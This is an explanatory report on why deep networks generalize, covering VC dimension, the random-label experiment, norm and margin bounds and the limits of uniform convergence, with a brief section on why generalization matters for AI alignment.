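# Theories of why deep networks generalize: how often they have been replaced, and what that means for AI alignment

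## Why it is puzzling that large networks predict new data well

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers train it on examples, such as pictures paired with the names of what they show, by changing the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the names. The goal is for the network to do well on new pictures too, which researchers call generalization. Large networks generalize far better than twentieth-century statistics gave reason to expect. Theorists have proposed explanations since the 1990s but have not settled on one.

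The question is still open at the end of 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), written by fourteen theorists who are optimistic about their field, acknowledges that no unified framework explains why or how networks learn what they learn, and that theory plays little part in the daily practice of building them. New theories are still being proposed, including *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* in May 2026 and *Neural Expansion*, which offers a "unified mechanism", in October.

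### One classifier and the words for describing it

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used it to train a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with 1,649,402 weights. The network takes in a picture as 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), passes them through layers of arithmetic that depend on the weights, and outputs one of the ten class names.

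The *training error* is the share of the 50,000 training pictures that the network gets wrong. The *test error* is the probability that it gets a new picture from the same source wrong. The *generalization gap* is the test error minus the training error. Nobody can compute the test error exactly without the whole source, but the 10,000 pictures kept out of training give a good estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that this estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true test error with 95 percent probability.

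The network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, determines which functions it can represent. These functions make up its *hypothesis class*. Each setting of the 1,649,402 weights gives one function, though many settings give the same one. The network has 33 weights for every training picture, which makes it *overparameterized*, meaning it has more parameters than training examples. Roughly speaking, training has to satisfy 50,000 conditions with 1.6 million unknowns, and this can have a vast number of solutions. A solution that fits every training picture, including mislabelled ones, *interpolates* the data.

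Networks are usually trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD. It starts from random weights and takes a small random batch of pictures. For each weight, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch. It then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. The loss is a smooth substitute for the error. It also depends on how confident a wrong answer was, so it changes gradually where a count of mistakes would jump. The loss can be pictured as altitude over a territory with one dimension per weight, called the *loss landscape*, on which SGD moves downhill. For an overparameterized network, this landscape typically has many points at or near the bottom, and the functions at two of them can agree on all 50,000 training pictures but disagree about new ones.

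A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it arrive at one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. Some of it comes from the architecture, and some from penalties that engineers add to the objective, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. The part that comes from the training method itself is the *implicit bias*. Linear models are the clearest example. Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD on a linear model always ends at a solution whose weights are small overall, even when the objective has no penalty for large weights.

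### Why a classical statistician expects overfitting

A learner can reach zero training error and still be useless on new data. *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning (Isola, 2024) gives the example of a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its label. It returns the right label for each stored picture but cannot label any other. Overfitting is a milder version of this failure. Isola illustrates it with noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 recovers the curve, while one of degree 20 swings wildly to pass through every point.

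Experience of this kind led to the U-shaped curve that Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the traditional view. As a model grows more complex, its training error keeps falling, but its test error falls at first and then rises. This is the reason for the old advice to choose a model with fewer parameters than data points, which *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) cites as traditional wisdom. Hastie and colleagues warned in a standard textbook that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", a line quoted in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024).

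The advice has a real argument behind it. If a function is fixed in advance, its error on 50,000 random pictures is close to its error on all pictures, for the same reason that a large random poll comes close to the election result. This reasoning fails for a trained network, because training chose the network using those same pictures. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them gets ten heads, and that person's result is no evidence that the coin is biased. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021), a doctoral thesis, discusses at length the mistake of ignoring this selection, because it is an easy mistake to make.

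The classical solution is *uniform convergence*, which means proving that training and test error are close for every function in the hypothesis class at once, so that the guarantee covers whichever function training picks. The guarantee weakens as the class gets richer, and rough arithmetic for the CIFAR-10 network shows how weak it can get. Call a function bad if it gets at least 20 percent of new pictures wrong. A given bad function has at most an 80 percent chance of being right on any one training picture, so its chance of being right on all 50,000 is at most 0.8^50,000, or about 1 in 10^4,845. But with 32 bits per weight, the weights have about 10^15,900,000 possible settings. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of about 10^15,900,000 on the probability that some bad function fits the training data perfectly, and a bound above 1 is useless. The same calculation gives a useful bound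 only for networks with up to about 500 weights.

A theorem of this general type, which puts a ceiling on the test error and holds with high probability, is a *generalization bound*. Nagarajan gives the standard form:

test error ≤ training error + (a constant) × √(p/m)

Here p is the number of parameters and m the number of training examples. For the CIFAR-10 network, √(p/m) is about 5.7, so the bound, ignoring the constant, limits the gap to about 570 percent. Error rates can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound is *vacuous*. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), written for philosophers, explains the methodological rule that such theorems support. To get a guarantee, a learner needs a simple hypothesis class, but not one so simple that even its best member performs poorly.

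None of this proves that the network will fail on new data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that a large value of a complexity measure means only that there is too little information to guarantee a small gap between training and test error. Researchers expected failure because of their experience with smaller models and because they had no argument for success.

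Nagarajan lists three classical safeguards against overfitting: having fewer parameters than examples, penalizing complexity, and stopping training before the fit is perfect. Zhang and colleagues trained Inception, a network with 1.6 million weights, without any of them. It classified all 50,000 training pictures correctly and 85.75 percent of the test pictures, where guessing would get 10 percent. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the pictures raised test accuracy to 89.05 percent, so these additions accounted for about three of the 79 points by which the network beat guessing. The network was large enough to memorize the training set, since it could also memorize labels assigned at random.

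Other networks in the same experiments sharpen the puzzle. These are the results with weight decay and random cropping both switched off:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% |
| Plain fully connected network | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |

Inception and AlexNet slide the same small filters across the whole picture, while the plain network treats each pixel position separately. The number of weights cannot explain the differences in the last column, because the three networks are similar in size and the largest performs worst. Training error and the data cannot explain them either, because all three networks have zero training error and were trained on the same pictures. That leaves inductive bias, and a theory of generalization has to specify what the bias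 is and why it suits photographs of frogs and trucks.

### Three things that go by the name of theory

Researchers use "theory of generalization" to mean a theorem, an explanation or a tool, and they often disagree about whether a theory has failed because they are using the term in different senses. To avoid similar confusion, Zhao (2026) clearly separates proven theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

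A theorem in this field is usually a generalization bound together with its assumptions. If the proof is correct, no experiment can overturn it. For example, the √(p/m) bound holds for both Inception and a model with ten parameters. But an experiment can show that the assumptions do not hold in practice, or that the bound is too high to be useful. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) describes many of the known bounds for neural networks as very weak or vacuous.

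An explanation identifies what about the network, the training or the data keeps the gap between training error and error on new data small. Nagarajan uses an example to show that a theorem can bound the error without explaining it. The unregularized network's measured error on 10,000 held-out pictures is 14.25 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality then puts a ceiling of about 15.6 percent on its error on new pictures. This bound is tight, but it relies only on the network having done well on the held-out pictures, so it doesn't explain why the network does well on new ones. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, though the thesis ends by questioning that rule.

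Researchers disagree about how tight a bound must be to explain generalization. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* requires a bound to be tight for overparameterized networks before it can explain their success. Nagarajan is more lenient and holds that a numerically absurd bound may still be informative if it changes as the actual gap between training and test error does, for instance by shrinking as the training set grows and increasing as the labels get noisier. The strict standard rules out most published bounds. Under the lenient one, someone has to judge which changes count, and Nagarajan grants that explanatory power is to that extent subjective.

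Another problem, raised by Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that explanations can go further than the theorems support. Many newer accounts hold that training favours simple functions, meaning those with small weights or a short description, and that simple functions generalize. But the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class, and nobody has a comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore think the newer accounts appeal to simplicity where earlier ones had a proof.

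A tool can predict how well a network will do, or help engineers train a better one, without providing a guarantee. One line of work, described in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, uses the complexity measures from generalization bounds to make predictions. If network A scores higher than network B, A should generalize worse, and experimenters can check whether it does. Nagarajan instead has two trained networks classify new, unlabelled pictures, and the rate at which they disagree is a remarkably precise estimate of the test error. Simon and colleagues want the whole field to aim for accurate predictions of the typical case instead of guarantees against the worst one.

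Generalization matters to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what humans want of them, because whether a system behaves as intended in new situations is a question about generalization. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose to "reduce alignment to generalization". They would train a system on many specific requirements and test whether it also meets requirements it has not seen, though they admit that choosing requirements that faithfully capture human intentions remains unsolved. Their simplest example is a cow detector that learned from cows on grass and may miss a cow on sand. This case is harder than anything in the CIFAR-10 experiment because the new picture no longer comes from the same source as the old ones, and the generalization gap as defined above does not cover it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025),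 in *You Are What You Eat*, add that two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so give different answers on other inputs. For this reason, they think testing alone cannot assure safety. Several well-known arguments about how AI systems come to have the wrong goals rely on one or another theory of why networks generalize, so errors in the theory carry over to the argument.

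### Seven theories and four fates

Seven families of theory have had a serious following. The dates are those of an early or defining publication:

- VC dimension (1971), which measures the richness of the hypothesis class.
- Norm and margin bounds (1998, with a new wave from 2015), which replace the number of weights with their size and with how clearly the network separates the classes.
- Flat minima (1997), the idea that good solutions lie where the loss landscape is level.
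- Double descent and benign overfitting (2019 and 2020), on how test error can fall again once a model is large enough to interpolate.
- The neural tangent kernel (2018), an exact treatment of infinitely wide networks.
- Singular learning theory (a 2009 book by Sumio Watanabe), a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function.
- PAC-Bayes bounds (1999) and the later compression bounds, whose defenders argue that no new theory was needed.

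This report uses four terms to describe what has happened to the seven theories. A theory is *refuted* if its central claim is false, *restricted* if the claim is true only in a narrower setting than its proponents had in mind, *absorbed* if a later account includes the theory as one of its parts, and *undecided* if researchers still dispute it. Two of these terms can apply to the same theory, since a bound may remain valid as a theorem even after the explanation based on it has been refuted. For each theory, the report covers what its proponents claimed, which result tested the claim, and what is left of it.

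## VC dimension and the random-label experiment

The number of weights is a crude measure of how rich a hypothesis class is. In 1971 the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways in which the functions in a class can label a finite set of points. The VC dimension, which is based on this count, became a standard basis for generalization bounds. Many researchers credit a 2016 experiment, in which networks memorized random labels, with ending its use as an explanation of deep learning.

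### Shattering points with lines

Suppose the hypothesis class consists of every way to split the plane with a straight line and label one side 0 and the other 1. Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labelings, and lines can produce all eight, because a line can leave all three points on one side or separate any one of them from the other two. A class that can produce every labeling of a set of points *shatters* the set.

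Four points have 16 labelings, and lines can never produce all of them. If the points are the corners of a rectangle, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners labeled 1 from the other pair labeled 0, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can give it a different label from those three. If three of the points are in a row, no line can give the middle one a different label from the two on either side.

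The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set that it shatters, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Lines only need to shatter one set of three points, so failing on three points in a row doesn't lower their VC dimension. Zhao gives the general rule that flat boundaries in n-dimensional space have VC dimension n + 1. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 numbers each, therefore has VC dimension 3,073, equal to its number of weights.

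The VC dimension of a class of functions can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. Zhao's example is the class sign(sin(ax)), which has one parameter, a, and an infinite VC dimension. With a large enough a, the wave oscillates fast enough to match any labeling of suitably chosen points, however many there are.

### From shattering to a bound

A class that cannot shatter large sets also cannot produce many labelings of them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different labelings of N points when N is larger than d. A hundred points have about 10^30 possible labelings, but by the exact form of the lemma, lines can produce at most 166,751 of them.

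This extends the poll argument to classes with infinitely many functions. The original argument multiplies the number of functions by the chance that a bad one looks good, which gives no useful bound when there are infinitely many functions, but the number of labelings is finite. In Zhao's sketch, the proof replaces the unknown test error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size. Two functions that agree on every point in both samples then count as one, and the lemma limits how many remain.

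The result is a uniform convergence bound like the earlier one, but with the VC dimension in place of the number of weights. The ceiling on the gap grows with the square root of the VC dimension and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, has a simple form of it:

test error ≤ training error + c × √((d + log(1/δ))/m)

Here d is the VC dimension, m the number of training examples, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and c a constant. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) gives a version with explicit constants, in which the gap is at most 2√(2(d ln(2em/d) + ln(2/δ))/m). With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this bound is about 8 percentage points for lines in the plane and about 148 for the linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures, so it is vacuous even for a model with no hidden layers.

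The central theorem about VC dimension is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem assumes that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source, but it assumes nothing else about the source. If a class has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples guarantees success on every source.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

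Most modern networks apply an operation called ReLU between their layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with p weights in L layers has a VC dimension at most of order pL log p. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order pL log(p/L), which is the same order at any depth engineers would use. A deep network can therefore have a larger VC dimension than a shallow one with the same number of weights.

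The construction stores many labels in the binary digits of each weight, which lets a network shatter more points than it has weights. It arranges the points in a table and gives each row one weight whose binary digits are the labels in that row. The first layer picks out the weight for the right row, and later layers extract its digits until they reach the right column. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million labels, which the network stores in 1,000 weights, plus the layers that read the digits. This requires weights of unlimited precision, which real computers can't store.

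For CIFAR-10, these results give an even weaker bound than the weight count did. The plain fully connected network from the earlier experiments has 1,735,178 weights in four layers, so pL log p is about 100 million. Dividing by 50,000 training pictures and taking the square root gives about 45, or 4,500 percent, before multiplying by any constant. Even if the VC dimension were only a million, less than the number of weights, the square root would be about 4.5, or 450 percent. Reducing that to 10 percent would take 100 million training pictures. In an April blog post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan (2026) concludes that, if the VC results are tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on data outside its training set.

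Theorists knew about this mismatch long before 2016. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014. But the VC dimension depends on the whole hypothesis class, and SGD may only ever reach a small part of it. If that part is simple enough, the classical explanation still holds for it. Researchers call the size of the reachable part the *effective capacity*, and Chan recalls cautious optimism in early 2016 that somebody would find the right way to measure it.

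### What Zhang and colleagues did

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a randomization test, a method from statistics. They took the CIFAR-10 training pictures and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so that a picture of a dog might get the label "airplane". The new labels stayed fixed throughout training. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, a network could fit them only by memorizing them. The researchers expected training to stall or slow down substantially.

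It did neither. They kept the same networks, SGD settings and step-size schedule, and switched off explicit regularization, meaning additions such as weight decay that engineers use to discourage overfitting. The last row of the table comes from training the full-sized Inception V3 network on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes.

| Network trained on random labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
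|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | 95.20% | 0.11% |

(Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers.) The test accuracies are what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random ImageNet labels, and they thought some tuning would probably raise the 95.20 percent training accuracy to 100. Memorizing the random labels took longer than learning the true ones, by a factor that Chan puts at between 1.5 and 3.5.

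The researchers also corrupted the pictures. In one run they shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, in another they shuffled each picture differently, and in a third they replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks fitted all of these too, and they fitted noise faster than random labels on real pictures, perhaps because noise pictures differ more from one another than two photographs of dogs do.

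Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of true and random labels, in which each label had some probability of being replaced with a random one. The networks reached zero training error on every mixture, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90 percent, the error rate of pure guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up whatever signal is left in the labels and memorize the rest by brute force. The intermediate mixtures are harder to reconcile with classical intuition than either extreme, because a single network memorizes thousands of wrong labels and still predicts better than chance.

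A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2m + n weights can fit any labeling of m points in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, so memorizing does not need an enormous network. The construction maps each picture to a single number, chosen so that all 50,000 numbers differ, and sorts the pictures by number. The network has one ReLU unit per picture, which switches on just below that picture's number. The picture with the smallest number activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can therefore choose the output weights in order, each setting the label of the next picture without changing the earlier labels.

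### Switching regularization on and off

Explicit regularization might also have reconciled these results with the classical theory, by confining training to a manageable part of a large class. The regularizers added only a few percentage points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they mattered more on ImageNet. With data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the pictures), weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 classified 77.84 percent of ImageNet test pictures correctly. Without them it classified 59.80 percent correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

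Most of the 18-point loss came from removing the extra pictures that data augmentation supplies. With augmentation alone, the network got 72.95 percent. Augmentation adds information about which changes leave a picture's meaning intact, which is different from penalizing complexity.

Regularization did not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 percent of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. Because some networks generalized without regularization and others memorized despite it, Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

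### The inference

The argument against the classical explanation takes five steps:

1. Trained on the true labels, the small Inception network had zero training error and a test error of 14.25 percent, so the gap was about 14 points.
2. Trained on random labels, it again had zero training error, but its test error was 90.22 percent, so the gap was about 90 points.
3. The architecture, the pictures, SGD and its settings were the same in both runs, and only the labels differed.
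4. A bound computed entirely from what stayed the same has one value for both runs. That value has to be at least 90 points, because otherwise the bound would be false for the random labels.
5. Such a bound cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, so the argument applies to it directly. The argument also rules out a defense based on effective capacity. If SGD could reach only a simple set of functions, uniform convergence would hold for that set, and the 90 percent test error on random labels would have come with a high training error, but the training error was zero.

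*Rademacher complexity*, the other standard measure, is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured. Each training picture gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the function in the class that agrees best with those labels is scored from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The Rademacher complexity is the average score over all random labelings, E[max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)], where σᵢ is the random label of picture xᵢ and h ranges over the class. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the actual pictures, so it can be small for a rich class if the data are simple. But networks that fit random labels perfectly must have a value near 1, the maximum, which makes any bound based on it trivial.

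*Uniform stability* is a property of the training method rather than the model class. It measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. Hardt, Recht and Singer had used it in 2016 to derive a bound for SGD, and Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper. The definition doesn't depend on the labels, so uniform stability also has the same value in both runs.

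The random-label argument does not apply to measures that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training found. Bounds based on the size of the weights are one example, though Zhang and colleagues doubted that the existing bounds explained their results.

### What fell and what stands

Chan's title says the paper killed deep learning theory, which Chan calls a bit of an exaggeration in the post. The experiment is consistent with the VC theorem. The theorem's bound has to hold for every possible source of data, including one that labels pictures at random, so it could not be lower than the 90-point gap between training and test error found on random labels. The theorem also allows a network to generalize well without a guarantee, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, can happen if the class of functions it can represent happens to suit photographs.

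The experiment refuted the explanation that networks generalize because the functions they can reach form a simple class, since the predictions that follow from it turned out to be wrong. When a reader asked what the results would have looked like if theories like VC dimension had been correct, Chan answered that memorizing random labels would have taken perhaps 100 times as many steps, or that the networks could not have done it at all for datasets of the size on which they generalize. VC theory still gives the exact conditions for learning with no assumption about the source of the data, but deep networks succeed on particular sources, and the theorem is of little help in explaining those cases.

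Zhang, Bengio and colleagues softened their wording between 2016 and 2021. They first wrote that their observations ruled out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as possible explanations. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), which republished the paper with a survey of later work, claimed only that the observations rule out "several standard generalization bounds". It added that the practical and descriptive value of such theories was still debated, and that a full mathematical account remained challenging. An accompanying commentary, *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, was more critical of the newer measures meant to replace them. Researchers had defined many ways to measure a trained network's effective number of parameters, but a large study had found that these correlated only weakly with good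 generalization.

### The objection from non-uniform learning

One reader objected under Chan's post that the classical theory already had an answer in 2016. The standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, published in 2014, covers *non-uniform learning*, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, dates back to Benedek and Itai in 1988. (The textbook also covers PAC-Bayes bounds.)

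Non-uniform learning starts by splitting a huge class of functions into a list of smaller classes, from simple to complex, before anyone sees the data. Each smaller class has its own VC bound. If there are k classes and each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, then all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This makes the bound for each class slightly looser, but every function gets a guarantee that depends on the first class on the list that contains it, rather than on the complexity of the whole collection.

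Suppose training on true labels produced a function from a class of VC dimension 500, while fitting random labels required a function from a class of VC dimension one million. Ignoring constants, the bound would be 10 percent for the true labels and 450 percent for the random labels. The bound would differ even though the network and the algorithm were the same in both runs, so the fourth step of the inference would fail.

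This shows that "classical theory cannot explain the experiment" is too strong as a general claim. Chan's own conclusion is narrower, covering only measures that depend on the hypothesis class and on data-independent properties of the algorithm. But the objection gives only the form of an explanation. A full explanation would have to identify an ordering of functions, fixed in advance, in which the functions that SGD finds on real data come early. It would also have to say why SGD finds them when its objective has no penalty for complexity. The reader suggested that SGD has a suitable implicit bias, but granted that ordering functions by the size of their weights had turned out to be wrong.

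Zhang and colleagues found that a model with smaller weights does not always generalize better. They fitted a linear model to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by choosing the smallest weights that fit the training labels exactly, and got a test error of 1.2 percent. When they first preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the test error fell to 0.6 percent, but the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

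Sterkenburg raises a different doubt, about whether non-uniform learning is useful even where it applies. If a class of functions has a finite VC dimension, one can calculate before training how many examples will be enough. In non-uniform learning, that number depends on the best function in the class, which nobody knows before training.

Some theorists have nonetheless moved towards bounds that differ from one trained network to another. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, criticize VC bounds for growing with model size. In their own bound, each layer contributes its width multiplied by the number of directions that its internal representations effectively use. In their experiments this quantity fell as the networks grew, whereas the VC dimension rises. However, to compute it from the training data alone, they need an additional condition on the representations,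 and they leave open when that condition holds.

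## Norm and margin bounds, and the limits of uniform convergence

The random-label experiment did not rule out generalization bounds that depend on the trained weights. A network trained on true labels might have smaller weights than one that had memorized random labels, or separate the classes by a wider margin, and a bound could use that difference.

### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

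The idea comes from linear models. Suppose a model computes w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and each input x has length at most R. The Rademacher complexity of this class of models, which measures how well they can match random +1 and −1 labels, is at most BR/√m, where m is the number of training examples. The w that best matches the random labels points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Because the signs are random, these vectors partly cancel, and their sum typically has length at most about R√m rather than Rm. Multiplying by B and dividing by m gives BR/√m, which does not depend on the number of weights.

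*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the advantage of the margin over the VC dimension with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. If the classifier does equally well as the inputs gain dimensions, the VC dimension can't explain this, because it grows with each added dimension. The margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example, may explain it because it can stay the same.

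Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended the idea to ReLU networks of any depth. In one important case, their bound on the Rademacher complexity is

√2 × 2^(d−1) × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_d‖ × R / √m

Here d is the number of layers and ‖W_k‖ is the Frobenius norm of layer k, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The proof removes one layer at a time, and each layer multiplies the bound by twice its norm. The bound does not depend on the layers' width, so it holds even for infinitely wide networks.

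This depends on how one measures size. For example, limiting only the length of each unit's incoming weights does not work for networks of three or more layers. Replacing a unit with many copies and averaging them in the next layer leaves the function unchanged but shrinks the weights that do the averaging. With enough copies, such a network can shatter any number of points with arbitrarily small weights.

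The bound still depends on depth. If each of five layers has a Frobenius norm of 10, the inputs have length 1 and there are 50,000 examples, the bound is about 10,000, and any bound of 1 or more is useless. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that no better analysis could remove this problem entirely, because when the only limit is on the overall size of the weights, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

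The size of the weights also means little by itself. Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the norm and all the outputs, but the network still picks the same class for every picture, so it makes the same number of errors. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) therefore divides the norms by the *margin*. The margin of an example is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Doubling the last layer also doubles the margin, so the ratio stays the same.

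### The spectrally normalized margin bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), which replaced most of the Frobenius norms with *spectral norms*. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix that leaves a list of 1,000 numbers unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of about 32, so the change makes a large difference when the norms are multiplied over many layers.

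With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every network and every margin γ above zero, up to constants and logarithms:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ‖X‖ × C × ln(W) / (γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m)

C = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2)

- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the inputs. It grows like √m, so the middle term shrinks like 1/√m if nothing else changes.
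- C is the *spectral complexity* of the trained network. Its first factor multiplies the spectral norms s of the L layers, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves a little. (This version assumes ReLU, which never stretches anything. Other operations add factors of their own.)
- The second factor of C depends on how far the weights of each layer are from a reference matrix that the theorist chooses before training. The distance b adds up, over all units in the layer, the lengths of the differences in their incoming weights. For AlexNet the reference can be zero.
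- γ is a free choice. A larger γ shrinks the middle term but counts more training examples as errors in the first.
- W is the largest width in the network and appears only inside a logarithm.

The proof replaces each layer with the closest entry in a finite list of approximations and counts how many entries the lists need. An approximation error in one layer is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each later layer before it reaches the output, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms.

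Bartlett and colleagues then tested the bound by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain SGD without regularization. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but when divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as the theory requires. The product of spectral norms also tracked the generalization gap closely during training. Because the measure has a different value for the two sets of labels, the argument against the VC dimension does not apply to it.

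Li and Xu computed the spectrally normalized measure for fully connected networks on MNIST and got values between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16, roughly a million times the VC-based measure for the same networks. By Nagarajan's lenient standard, a bound this loose could still be informative if it rose and fell with the actual generalization gap.

### More data, worse bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how norm and margin bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST subsets of different sizes. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when the network classified 99 percent of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

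The test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. The distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and others rose as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37 percent of its former value, while the bounds became almost five times as large. The older VC bound shrinks with more data, as 1/√m.

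They tried several ways to rescue the bounds. Measuring distance from some better central point than the starting weights would not help, because networks trained on two different samples from the same starting weights also ended up farther apart as m grew. Setting γ to the median margin slowed the growth to m^0.48, but then half the training examples counted as errors. Other settings gave milder results:

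| Network and training | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one example per SGD step | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 |
| Five layers, 32 examples per SGD step | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.07 |

With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell as the training set grew, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which the bounds count as complexity even though it does not hurt predictions.

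### A classifier that fails on the mirror image of its training set

Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which uniform convergence itself fails, so replacing these norms with any others would not help there.

Each input has two parts. The first is a short signal, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second is noise in D dimensions, with D much larger than m. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so every noise vector has squared length about 32. The classifier is linear, starts with all weights at zero, and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each training example. Its final signal weights are 2mu, and its final noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

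The classifier's output, which should have the same sign as the label, can be worked out in three cases:

- **A new input.** The signal part contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y. The new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so the noise part contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, that is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 4 new inputs in 100,000.
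- **A training input.** The signal again contributes 4y. The noise vector now lines up with its own copy inside the weights and contributes about 32y. The total is about 36y, which is correct by a wide margin.
- **A training input with its noise reversed.** The signal contributes 4y and the noise −32y. The total is about −28y, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore misclassifies every training example when the noise is reversed, even though it is almost perfect on new data. A Gaussian vector and its negative are equally likely, so the reversed set was as likely to occur as the original.

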